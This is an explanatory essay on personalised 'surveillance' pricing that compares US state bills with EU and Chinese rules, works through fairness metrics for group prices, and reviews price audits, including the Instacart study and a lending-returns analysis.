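Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill that covered both prices and wages. He objected to its breadth and possible unintended consequences, especially the risk that it would prevent genuine discounts. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* (2026) explains that this risk is hard to avoid because whenever one of two customers gets a discount, the second pays more than the first. Legislators therefore have to decide which differences are acceptable or forbid only increases.

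### The case for and against a ban

Supporters of bans on personalised pricing object first to its secrecy. The State of New Jersey says that the practice lets retailers base prices on individual shoppers' characteristics, often without their knowledge. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that one investigation found Target's app priced the same television at $499 or $599 depending on the shopper's location. Retail analyst Neil Saunders says in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that shoppers would find it very difficult to detect personalised prices. He also doubts that the practice is common among mainstream retailers, so the bans may change few prices at first.

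Some supporters of a ban on personalised pricing care as much about the data as about the price. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treats personalised pricing as one result of companies' harvesting of personal data. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to support a ban even if it leaves average prices unchanged.

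Julie Menin, who leads the New York City Council, says personalised pricing worsens the city's "affordability crisis". The Business Council of New York State agrees in *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026) that companies should not use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but objects that the state's bills would also stop companies from charging people less. Catherine Blakespear, a state senator who supported California's bill, replied that shops offered sales and coupons long before they could track their customers, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

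Economics gives both sides some support. If a ban returned the lamp shop to its best single price, group A would gain, but group B would lose and two of its members would no longer buy a lamp. At ZipRecruiter, most customers would have paid less with personalised prices than with the best single price, even though customers as a whole would have lost. A complete ban is therefore likely to hurt some price-sensitive buyers even where it helps consumers overall. If sellers compete strongly, it could hurt consumers overall.

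Exceptions for discounts reduce that harm, but they weaken the protection for people who would pay more. Connecticut's exceptions let a shop keep most of its targeted discounts and charge everyone else a high advertised price. New Jersey's are narrower, so a price-sensitive shopper there who belongs to no eligible group and has not joined a loyalty scheme could lose a discount.

### The EU's notice and China's test of reasonableness

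Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if the price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay. They also don't have to give notice of a price that changes with demand in the same way for everyone.

China regulates the price difference itself. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, after complaints that apps charged regular customers more than new ones. Article 21 forbids companies from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on consumers' preferences, buying habits or other characteristics. The ban applies whether or not the customer belongs to a protected group, but companies may personalise prices if the differences are reasonable.

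The rules don't define "unreasonable". China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms give some idea of its meaning, although they concern companies that dominate a market. They list limited-time offers for new users and random differences that follow fair rules as justifications for different treatment. A random price test might therefore be acceptable in China, but a higher price for a loyal customer who is unlikely to leave would be much harder to justify.

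The Chinese rules also require companies to offer users a version of the service that is not based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. This would let Daniel avoid a personalised page, but he might still see the expensive products first if the shop's standard ranking favours high-margin products.

### A price, a coupon and a ranking

Suppose that Alder and Birch are now large supermarkets with websites, so that the food laws could apply to them. In the first case, Alder advertises no price for a bag of coffee and uses personal data to quote Ruth $10 and Daniel $12 for it. In the second, Alder advertises the coffee at $12 and emails only Ruth a $2 coupon, because its system predicts that she won't buy otherwise. In the third, Birch charges everyone the same price for each coffee, but uses personal data to put an $8 bag first on Ruth's page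 and a $15 bag first on Daniel's.

| Law | Personal price | Personal coupon | Personal ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York (2025) | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Maryland | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, unless the clause on protected class data applies |
| Connecticut | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| New Jersey | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless it meets the terms for public discounts or loyalty schemes | Probably allowed |
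| EU | Notice | Probably a notice | No price notice |

New York's act appears to cover coupons, although it does not mention them. It exempts lower prices for existing subscribers, and that exemption would be pointless if the act did not apply to discounts. In the EU, Ruth's coupon probably requires a notice because an automated system chose her for a lower price. No notice would be required if an employee had picked her by hand.

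Almost none of these laws cover Birch's ranking. New York's act applies to a business that "sets the price of a specific good or service", Connecticut's ban applies to "a customized price", and Maryland's price ban applies to setting a higher price for food. Birch does none of these things, since Ruth and Daniel would each pay $8 for the first bag and $15 for the second. The One Fair Price Act would not change this in New York, because it also concerns different prices for the same goods.

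New Jersey's act is slightly more open to argument, because its definition of a price includes an advertisement. Daniel could argue that Birch varied the price it advertised to him by putting a different coffee at the top of his page. But the act forbids using personal data to determine or vary the sale price of groceries, and its definition of surveillance pricing requires "price variation". A court would probably find no price variation, since each bag of coffee costs the same for everybody.

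Maryland's clause on protected class data is the most likely to apply to product rankings, because it covers how a shop offers and advertises products and doesn't mention price. If Birch's system used data that revealed Daniel's ethnicity, and as a result made cheap coffee harder for him to find, the state could argue that the system had denied him an advantage. The clause would not help him if the system had used only data that did not identify a protected trait, even if people of his ethnicity mostly saw the expensive coffee.

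The EU has separate rules on rankings. Online marketplaces must explain the main factors that determine the order of their search results. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling. Neither rule applies to Birch if it sells only its own stock.

A shop could use a ranking to get around a ban on personalised prices. Suppose Alder sells the same coffee under two labels, at $10 and $12, and hides the cheaper one from Daniel. The EU's note to the OECD treats hiding cheaper products as close to personalised pricing, but the EU's price notice would not clearly apply. In Connecticut or New Jersey, Daniel would have to persuade the authorities or a court that the two labels were one product with two prices. His argument would be much weaker if the coffees differed even slightly.

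## Measuring fairness between groups of consumers

Judging whether one group of customers does worse than another requires choosing what to compare. The obvious measures are the prices customers face, whether they buy, and how much they gain if they do.

Price parity holds when two groups face the same average price. Access parity holds when the shop serves the same share of each group. Surplus parity holds when the average member of each group gets the same consumer surplus. If a group has n members, each with a willingness to pay v and a price p, the three quantities are

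average price = (sum of p over all members) / n

share served = (number of members with v at least p) / n

average surplus = (sum of v − p over the members who buy) / n.

Parity means a group gap of zero. The ten-customer lamp shop scores as follows under the three ways of pricing it has tried.

| | One price of $40 | $60 for A, $30 for B | A price for each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average price in A and B | $40 and $40 | $60 and $30 | $68 and $34 |
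| Served in A and B | 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 and 5 of 5 |
| Average surplus in A and B | $28 and $2 | $12 and $6 | $0 and $0 |

A single price does best on price parity. Personal prices (first-degree price discrimination) do best on surplus parity, because they leave nobody in either group with any surplus. They do as well as group prices on access parity, since the shop serves equal shares of A and B under both. Personal prices therefore pass two of the three tests.

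It passes because a gap measures only the difference between the groups, not how well either is doing. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) contrasts parity with a Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off fare. The paper applies this standard to prices and sales, as a cap on the highest price or a floor under the lowest share served. Applied to surplus at the lamp shop, the standard favours group prices, because B is never better off than A and its members get $6 on average under group prices, $2 under the single price and nothing under personal prices.

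The consumer-friendly grouping from the discussion of personalised prices is a harder case. The shop sorted its ten customers into three mixed groups, charged $20, $30 and $40. If the one B customer willing to pay $40 is in the $20 group, A's members face an average price of $36 and B's face $26. Everyone buys, and average surplus is $32 in A and $8 in B. A and B both do better than under any of the three schemes in the table, but the surplus gap between them is $24. A regulator who looked only at that gap would prefer the scheme that leaves every customer with no surplus, because its gap is zero.

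*Fair Price Discrimination* (2023) examines how grouping buyers affects the distribution of surplus among those who value the product differently. It looks for groupings that score well on measures that reward a more balanced distribution, rather than just maximizing total surplus.

### Why the standards conflict

*Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) studies a seller that sets one price for each of two groups. It uses the three standards above and adds a fourth, which compares the average willingness to pay of the people in each group who don't buy. The idea is that going without is a bigger loss to someone who wanted the product more. Under the lamp shop's group prices, the person in A who goes without would have paid up to $40 and the one in B up to $20, so the gap is $20.

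The four quantities are tied together by simple arithmetic. In any group,

average willingness to pay = (share not served × their average willingness to pay) + average surplus + (share served × price).

For A this is 0.2 × $40 + $12 + 0.8 × $60 = $68, and for B it is 0.2 × $20 + $6 + 0.8 × $30 = $34. If the groups matched on all four standards, these sums would be equal. Two groups that differ in average willingness to pay therefore can't match on all four.

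Under common demand curves, a seller usually cannot meet even two of the standards at once. Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 in one group and from $0 to $60 in another. At prices of $50 and $30, half of each group buys, but buyers gain an average of $25 in the first group and $15 in the second. For evenly spread groups like these, Cohen and colleagues prove that price parity and their fourth standard are the only two that can be met together while both groups are buying.

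Personal prices at the lamp shop meet both access parity and surplus parity without contradicting the proof, which assumes a single price per group. At a single price of $50, someone who would pay $80 keeps $30 of surplus, and the seller can't take it without losing other buyers. A seller who sets a price for each person can serve the same people and leave them no surplus. The arithmetic still holds if "price" means the average price paid, so the whole $34 difference between A and B in willingness to pay becomes a difference in price.

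### A little price parity and too much of it

A regulator could limit the price gap between groups without forbidding it. For example, a shop with no costs might have two groups of customers. The most each customer would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 among the 200 people in the high-value group, and from $0 to $30 among the 60 people in the low-value group. Without a limit, the shop maximizes profit by charging the high-value group $50 and the low-value group $15.

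| Largest gap allowed | Prices | Buyers | Profit | Surplus, high-value group | Surplus, low-value group | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | $50 and $15 | 100 and 30 | $5,450 | $2,500 | $225 | $8,175 |
| $25 | $45 and $20 | 110 and 20 | $5,350 | $3,025 | $100 | $8,475 |
| $15 | $40 and $25 | 120 and 10 | $5,050 | $3,600 | $25 | $8,675 |
| $10 | $50, no sales to the other group | 100 and 0 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $0 | $7,500 |

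The first two limits raise total welfare by reducing misallocation. Sales stay at 130, but more of the products go to people who value them highly. Narrowing the gap from $35 to $25 costs the shop $100 of profit and adds $300 of welfare, while narrowing it further to $15 costs another $300 of profit and adds only $200 of welfare.

With a limit of $10, the shop earns more by not selling to the low-value group at all, so it goes back to charging $50. No one is better off than with no limit, and some are worse off. The shop makes this switch at a gap of about $13.80, so a limit of $14 is close to the best possible and a limit of $13 is as bad as any. Cohen and colleagues find the same pattern for straight-line demand in general, with the best and worst levels of price parity right next to each other. A regulator who doesn't know the demand curves would have trouble telling whether a given limit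 is above or below the switching point.

A second problem is that the low-value group loses at every step in the table, which can't be seen from the welfare totals. A little price parity raises total welfare here because the other group's gain exceeds the combined losses of the low-value group and the shop. If the low-value group is poor, a rule that seems to protect the poor reduces their surplus from $225 to $100 at the first step.

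Access parity pushes prices the other way. Suppose each product now costs the shop $10. It charges $55 and $20, which serves 45 percent of the high-value group and 33 percent of the low-value group. The most profitable prices that serve equal shares are about $56 and $17, so access parity widens the price gap. It also lowers total welfare by about $34. Cohen and colleagues prove that under linear demand, access parity always lowers both profit and total consumer surplus, which they call a lose-lose outcome. But the low-value group gains about $75 in this example, so the rule may still be justified if a dollar to that group counts for more than a dollar to anyone else.

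The fourth standard has the best record on total welfare. When demand is linear, tightening it always raises total welfare, but this can happen even as the low-value group stops buying completely. That seems to me more a reason to distrust total welfare as the only test of a fairness rule than a reason to adopt the standard.

Regulators also have to decide how to express a limit on the price gap between groups. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, prefer to limit the gap to a fraction of what the seller would otherwise choose rather than to a fixed dollar amount, because the same fraction can apply to every product, whatever its price. But under a fractional limit, sellers that would have set the widest gaps are still allowed wider gaps than others. The seller must also learn what it would have charged without the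 rule, and Chen and colleagues show that this greatly increases the revenue lost to learning. If the number of selling periods grows a hundredfold, that loss grows about fortyfold, compared with tenfold under a fixed dollar limit.

A limit can also apply to individual prices regardless of group. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, consider a cap on the difference between the highest and lowest personal price. If the lamp shop knew what everyone would pay but had to keep its prices within $20 of each other, it would charge between $30 and $50. Profit would fall from $510 to $390, consumer surplus would rise from zero to $100, and total welfare would fall by $20 because the customer willing to pay only $20 would no longer buy. This matches the general result for common demand curves that tighter caps move surplus from the seller to consumers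 and reduce the total. But all of the $100 goes to group A, so a cap that helps consumers as a whole may do nothing for the group a regulator wants to help.

### Comparing like with like

Shops accused of charging two groups different prices often answer that the groups differ in some way that justifies it. Kallus and Zhou distinguish marginal price parity, which compares the groups' average prices, from conditional price parity, which requires the same price for people who share the same permitted features. The shop that charged $60 in the East and $30 in the West met the conditional standard, since customers in the same region paid the same price whatever their group. The groups' average prices still differed by $18 because most of group X lived in the East.

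The two standards can even call for opposite changes to the same price. Suppose a shop charges regular customers more than occasional ones.

| | Occasional shoppers | Regulars | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group X | 90 people at $10 | 10 people at $40 | $13 |
| Group Y | 10 people at $20 | 90 people at $30 | $29 |

Conditional parity requires lowering group X's price among regulars, where X faces the higher price, while marginal parity requires raising X's prices because X's overall average is much lower. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example.

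Kallus and Zhou suggest marginal parity for ordinary consumer goods and conditional parity for loans and insurance, where some customers cost more to serve than others. They consider access relevant in every market, especially for goods such as vaccines. Using a Swedish survey about a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, they estimated that 24.2 percent of people on low incomes would take it at the most profitable single price and 27.5 percent at personalised prices. Personalised prices would also raise revenue slightly. The survey asked about hypothetical prices, so real take-up might differ, but requiring equal prices could reduce access here.

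Conditioning on cost, which seems the least controversial adjustment, assumes that cost differences come from the customers and not from the shop's decisions. Suppose deliveries to the East cost $6 more because the shop built its warehouse in the West. If an analyst compares only people who cost the same to serve, the measured gap leaves out that $6 and therefore the effect of the warehouse's location. The adjustment also assumes that the shop estimates costs equally well for both groups.

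Comparing prices only between consumers with the same willingness to pay controls for too much. Suppose one person in group A and one in group B would each pay at most $40 for a lamp. Under first-degree price discrimination, both pay $40. The same holds at every other level of willingness to pay, so this comparison shows no gap between the groups even though the pricing scheme is the worst possible one for consumers.

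### Matched pairs

Strack and Yang study a strict version of price parity, in which a seller must offer each price to the same share of both groups. The rule applies among buyers who cost the same to serve, and a seller that knows what each person would pay can still set many different prices.

If somebody in A faces a price of $70, somebody in B must also face $70. The seller can therefore treat its customers as pairs, one from each group, and pick a price for each pair. If it has no costs, it should charge either the lower of the two values and sell to both people, or the higher one and sell to one. For a pair who would pay $60 and $50, a price of $50 brings in $100, while a price of $60 brings in only $60. For a pair who would pay $90 and $20, the seller does better charging $90 and losing the second customer, because selling to both would bring in only $40.

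The remaining decision is whom to pair with whom. At the lamp shop, the most profitable arrangement is this one.

| Would pay, A | Would pay, B | Price for both | Who buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | $40 | $40 | Both |
| $60 | $50 | $50 | Both |
| $70 | $30 | $70 | Only A |
| $80 | $30 | $80 | Only A |
| $90 | $20 | $90 | Only A |

Both groups face an average price of $66, so the shop passes. It earns $420, compared with $280 from a single price. The shop quotes three people in B prices they could never accept, only so that it can charge $70, $80 and $90 in A and still pass. A's members keep $2 on average, and B's keep nothing.

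Kallus and Zhou define a version of price parity that counts only people who buy. It would detect this trick, because buyers in A pay $66 on average and buyers in B pay $45. No group standard would detect the spread of prices within each group, from $40 to $90. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats that spread as a separate fairness problem and measures it by comparing each person's price with the average price offered to their friends.

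In Strack and Yang's general model, people in the middle of the range keep some surplus, people at the top pay the most they are willing to pay, and some at the bottom can't buy. Which group does better depends partly on the groups' relative sizes. Suppose A has nine people for every one in B, and the seller matches nine people in A who would pay $40 for a lamp with one in B who would pay $50. A price of $40 sells ten lamps and a price of $50 sells one, so the seller charges $40 and the person in B keeps $10 of surplus. If B were the larger group, the seller would charge $50, so people in B would keep no surplus and people in A wouldn't buy. The seller tailors its prices to the larger group, whose average surplus shrinks as its share of the customers grows.

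A regulator might respond by equalising transactions as well as quotes, so that both groups buy equally often at the same prices. The seller then earns the most by ranking each group by willingness to pay, pairing members of the two groups in that order, and charging both people in each pair the lower of their two values. At the lamp shop, those prices are $20, $30, $30, $40 and $50. Everybody buys, and the shop earns $340. But B's members now pay what the lamps are worth to them, while A's members pay an average of $34 less than the lamps are worth to them.

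In the general model, this second rule lowers the surplus of the low-value group, which usually has some under the first. In the lamp example, group B had no surplus to lose, and it gains by the access standard because the shop now serves all five of its members instead of two. Strack and Yang warn about lost surplus, so someone who cares mainly about access could reasonably prefer the stricter rule.

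The model assumes the seller knows a great deal, but the solution is similar in an extension where the seller sees only a noisy signal of each person's value. The seller must also know each customer's group to build the pairs, so a rule meant to prevent disparate impact would push the seller towards disparate treatment.

### Equal errors can mean worse prices

Fairness audits of machine learning often test whether a model predicts equally well for each group. Kallus and Zhou found that the size of a prediction error does not show whether a customer pays too much, and Elmachtoub and colleagues show that forcing errors to be equal across groups can cause harm.

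If one group's purchases are too erratic for any model to predict well, the only way to equalise the errors is to predict the other group's purchases less accurately. Suppose the other group actually buys 100 − p lamps at a price of p dollars, as in the earlier example of pricing errors. The model can make the slope too steep or too shallow by the same amount.

| Sales the model predicts | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit |
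| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 − p (correct) | $50 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 100 − 1.25p | $40 | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| 100 − 0.75p | $67 | $556 | $2,222 |

Both wrong models satisfy the fairness rule equally well, and the fitting software may return either. If each is equally likely, average consumer surplus falls to $1,178. Equal errors in the slope produce unequal errors in the price, and the overcharge is larger than the undercharge. In that example, by contrast, the pricing errors were equal and helped buyers on average.

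A Rawlsian cap can do better in such a case. If the model has set a price of $67, a cap of $55 raises consumer surplus to about $1,013 and profit to $2,475, because it moves the price closer to the right one. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that caps can help both consumers and the shop whenever a model overcharges the group with the higher price, though a shop that estimated demand correctly would lose profit.

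### When every product has one price

At Birch, each kettle costs the same for everyone, so price parity in its original sense holds automatically. The nearest substitute is to compare the average price of the products each group sees. Priyanshu and colleagues measured their AI assistants this way and also split the gap into steering towards higher-quality options and steering towards more expensive options of the same quality.

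Suppose Birch sells plain kettles at $20 and $24 and temperature-controlled ones at $50 and $58. Ruth's group sees the $20 kettle 80 percent of the time and the $50 one otherwise, for an average price of $26. Daniel's group sees the $24 and $58 kettles half the time each, for an average of $41. If Daniel's group saw the same mix of types but in the versions Ruth's group sees, its average would be $35. So $9 of the $15 gap comes from the type of kettle, which may reflect taste, and $6 comes from more expensive versions of the same type. That $6 is the part most like an ordinary price difference, and it is hard to defend unless the more expensive versions are better in some way.

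A gap in average price doesn't measure value for money. A better measure is the surplus a person loses by buying the product on the page instead of the best one in the shop. Daniel lost $7 this way when he bought the $50 kettle instead of the plain one. Averaging these losses within each group gives a version of surplus parity for recommendations. Calculating the losses requires an estimate of what each product is worth to each person, which a purchase log doesn't contain.

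Recommendation researchers usually fall back on relevance, the system's own score for how well a product suits a person. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, measure a group's loss as the average of

1 − (relevance of the products shown) / (relevance of the best list available).

When Birch had room for one kettle and ranked by margin, it showed Ruth the kettle she was most likely to buy, so her loss was zero. It showed Daniel a kettle he would buy with probability 0.10, when he would have bought another with probability 0.30, so his loss was 67 percent. Seputis and colleagues reduce the losses of the worst-served groups instead of equalising losses across all groups. They also set a minimum for the expected value of sales, which puts their method under the same commercial pressure as a real shop. In their experiments, the method narrowed the gaps between groups while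 largely preserving overall relevance.

However, relevance does not account for price. If Daniel were more likely to buy the $50 kettle than the plain one, showing it to him would count as no loss, even though he would be $7 worse off.

A shop can also measure access by counting how many people in each group find the cheapest suitable product among, say, the first five on the page. Somebody has to define "suitable" before looking at the results, which can be difficult. A minimum capacity might be enough for a kettle, but health insurance has to cover a person's medicines, and the cheapest plan that does so may be very different from the cheapest plan overall.

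The easiest fairness measure to judge is whether an assistant follows instructions, because users have said what they want. If people in two groups ask for the cheapest flight, the assistant should carry out the request equally often for both, and any amount above the lowest fare counts against it. The test applies only when users state a preference, so it can't assess answers to a request like "find me a flight."

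Each metric fits a different complaint, and a shop can pass most of them without doing much about it.

| Complaint | Metric | How a shop could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I pay more for the same thing | Price gap among people who cost the same to serve | Quote high prices to people who won't buy |
| People like me can't afford it | Share of each group served | Charge everyone all they would pay |
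| People like me get a worse deal | Average surplus lost or kept in each group | Treat both groups equally badly |
| I see dearer products | Average price shown, split by type of product | Show everyone dear products |
| The cheap one is hard to find | Share shown the cheapest suitable product | Define "suitable" narrowly |
| It ignored what I asked for | Share of requests carried out | Ignore both groups equally often |

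Reporting each group's result alongside the gap would expose most of these evasions, because readers could then see when a gap of zero comes from two equally bad results.

When comparing recommendations between groups, a shop will most want to adjust for preference. Birch could say that Daniel's group sees more temperature-controlled kettles because its members like them, and that the gap vanishes among people with the same tastes. But Birch infers tastes from clicks and purchases on pages it arranged itself. If Daniel has always seen the expensive kettle first, he has probably clicked on it more than he would have otherwise, so Birch now classifies him as someone who likes expensive kettles. Comparing him only with others classified the same way would make the gap disappear, even if the ranking had created the preference. A questionnaire he filled in before seeing any recommendations would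 be better evidence of what he likes.

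## What audits can detect

The measures of fairness between groups all need data on what a seller offered and to whom. A customer who suspects unfair treatment can usually see only what the seller offered her. An audit tests a stated claim, and its results can't support a stronger one.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel compare screens and find that Alder offers the same kettle to her for $30 and to him for $36. This shows that offers differ, but not that Alder used personal data to set the prices, because a random price test could have produced the same difference. A comparison of only two people also can't show whether prices differ between women and men in general.

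An auditor can show that offers differ by comparing what two buyers are offered at the same moment. Showing that personal data caused the difference is usually harder, because the auditor has to change the data and hold everything else constant. Showing a difference between protected groups is usually harder still, because the auditor needs many people from each group and has to know who belongs to which. A group difference doesn't require personal data, though, since prices that vary only by store can produce one.

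The claims also matter under different laws. Hardly any law forbids offers merely because they differ. New York's notice requirement and the three state bans depend on whether a seller used personal data, while disparate impact law depends on the gap between groups.

### The Instacart study

In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), published that December, describes five sessions. In each, volunteers filled their online carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time. They sent in screenshots and bought nothing. Four sessions took place by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. The stores were three Safeways and two Targets.

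In all, 437 people reported prices, but the researchers could use only 193 of the submissions. Many of the others had missing items, the wrong size of a product or the wrong store.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74 percent of the items. Where prices varied, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. A box of corn flakes at one Safeway, for example, cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent on average. In Seattle the same groceries cost some shoppers $114.34, others $119.85 and the rest $123.93.

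This is strong evidence that offers differed. Everybody shopped from the same store at the same time, so changes in demand or local costs can't explain the gaps. The volunteers who shopped together in the conference room got results similar to those from the video calls. In November another 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

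The evidence for the study's best-known number, $1,200 a year, is much weaker. Instacart's website estimated that each member of a family of four spends $363 a month on groceries. That is $17,424 a year for the family, and 7 percent of it is about $1,220. But the 7 percent is the gap between the highest and lowest basket totals, so a family would lose $1,200 only if it saw the highest total all year and would otherwise have seen the lowest. In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, Instacart objects that the calculation assumes the results of short, random tests would stay the same for a year. The objection is sound unless the same families were repeatedly put in the higher-priced groups, which the study could not test because it followed each volunteer for only about an hour.

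Instacart says it assigned customers to prices at random, by product category and store, and that neither it nor its retailers used personal data to set item prices. The screenshots can't show whether this is true. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for the whole basket. Assigning each shopper to a group at random would produce that pattern, but so would sorting shoppers by income.

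Groundwork Collaborative and its partners looked for signs of sorting by comparing prices across age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart. They found only small differences that could easily be chance, which is some evidence for Instacart's account. However, the volunteers weren't representative of the country, and some opened an account just for the test, so Instacart had much less data on them than on a customer with years of orders.

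The screenshots also couldn't show who had set the prices. Instacart said that retailers control their own prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it added its own charge to Target's public prices and had been testing how large to make that charge.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that it was stopping all such tests immediately. It had offered them to retailers since 2023 and wouldn't say how many customers they had affected, according to AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers can still charge different prices in different stores. Retailers and food brands can also still test discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Anyone repeating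 the study would therefore have to record discounts as well as prices.

### Two questions that need different tests

An auditor who wants to know whether Alder uses purchase history to set prices could create 200 accounts and randomly assign each one to browse and buy either expensive or cheap things for a month. All 200 accounts would then check the price of the steel kettle at the same moment from the same city. If Alder is also running a random price test, it would vary prices in both groups alike, so a difference between the groups' average prices that is too large for chance must come from the accounts' histories.

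A site's random test would ruin an audit that used only two accounts. Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce*, a guide for journalists, warns that a site's own experiments can look like noise or confusing irregularities to someone studying it from outside.

A test for gaps between protected groups has to preserve most of the differences between customers that a controlled test removes. Suppose a retailer charges more in districts without a rival shop, and most people in those districts belong to an ethnic minority. An auditor who gives every account the same address, device and history will find no gap, because address, the proxy that causes it, no longer varies. To find what members of each group pay, the auditor needs real people with their own addresses and histories, or records of them.

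### How auditors build a comparison

Auditors have four main designs to choose from.

| Design | What the auditor controls | What can mislead | Protected traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated accounts | Device, location, history and timing | Random price tests, and histories too thin to trigger personalisation | Only those the auditor invents |
| Matched volunteers | Product, place and roughly the time | Short delays, random price tests, and who volunteers | Known if volunteers report them |
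| Synthetic users of AI assistants | Everything the assistant reads about the user | Answers that vary by chance, and unrealistic profiles | Only those the auditor invents |
| Company records | Nothing, though the auditor can compare customers with the same recorded data | Missing data, and customers who left or were refused | Rarely recorded, so usually estimated |

Some of the best audits combine real users with automated browsers. When Hannak and colleagues studied American shopping sites, they paired each real user with an automated browser that stored no cookies and ran the same searches at the same time, as one of them explained in The Conversation. Two of these clean browsers can show different pages because stock has changed or different data centres handled the requests, according to Northeastern University's *Study: some online shoppers pay more than others*. Auditors can therefore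 detect personalisation only where real users' pages differ by more than the clean browsers' pages do.

*Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, a 2013 project, used volunteers to choose which shops to examine. The researchers gave them a browser extension that checked prices from several places at almost the same time, then studied the shops with the most price variation in more depth.

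Timing is a bigger problem when prices change by the minute. For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, Consumer Reports asked 174 volunteers in 18 states to price the same Uber and Lyft rides in March and April 2026. The median gap between the lowest and highest prices was around 50 percent. Both companies replied that the requests weren't equivalent, according to Fox LA's *Same rides, different prices*. Uber said its fares update in real time, and Lyft said that two minutes can make a big difference. The volunteers had priced each route at roughly the same time, with some requests in the same minute (Consumer Reports, 2026). A better check would give some volunteers two identical new accounts. If fares differ as much between one volunteer's two accounts as they do between different volunteers, personal data probably isn't the reason.

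The gap between the highest and lowest price also tends to grow with the number of people in the test, a weakness that affects the Instacart figures too. If fares vary randomly with a standard deviation of $2, the expected gap is about $2.30 with two riders and $6.20 with ten, even though every rider faces the same odds. The difference between two groups' average fares doesn't grow in this way.

AI assistants are easier to test because an auditor can make up every detail about the user, though this makes the test less realistic. Priyanshu and colleagues named all their users, wealthy and poor, Alex so that associations with a name couldn't affect the results. Their design therefore can't detect differences in treatment by sex or ethnicity.

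*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied such signals for providers rather than customers. In a randomised test of seven language models, doctors whose names suggested that they were women or from a minority had a small advantage. This never appeared in the models' explanations, so asking an assistant to justify its choice can't replace testing it. The paper recommends running the same test on every new model, which it says takes a day.

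One answer from an AI assistant shows very little, because the same question can produce different answers. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to several AI services three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only 18 percent of the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, if Ruth and Daniel get different suggestions from ChatGPT, chance may well explain the whole difference.

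Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also compared the chat websites that ordinary users see with the APIs that developers use to send questions. For the same question at nearly the same moment, the website and API versions of ChatGPT shared only 12 percent of the web domains they cited. Most audits, including that of Priyanshu and colleagues, use APIs for at least some models, so their results may not exactly match what consumers see.

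### What a lender's own records added

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses loan records that no group of volunteers could collect. An American online lending platform supplied data on 79,251 personal loans from 2019, including every fact about the borrower that its risk model used and every monthly repayment. Software made all approval and pricing decisions. Lenders may not ask for race on such loans, so the platform estimated it from surnames and addresses, and estimated gender from first names.

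Coots and colleagues compared the lender's profits on loans to each group, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, each group's loans should earn about the same return. Comparing interest rates would have been misleading, since a group may pay more simply because more of its members fail to repay.

Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000, expects ten borrowers to repay nothing, and wants to earn 8 percent. It has to collect $1,200 from each of the other 90. If only nine fail to repay, the lender earns 9.2 percent, and the borrowers have paid too much for the risk they posed.

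| Borrowers | Lender's annual return |
| --- | --- |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Women paid too much relative to their risk, and Black borrowers paid too little. The result for Black borrowers is the opposite of what many people would expect, and a comparison of interest rates alone could easily have missed it.

The records also let Coots and colleagues test several explanations. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets were higher for Black borrowers and for men, which should have pushed the gaps the other way. Another possible explanation was that those groups were better at shopping around. Using 125,345 later applications, they estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the pattern remained.

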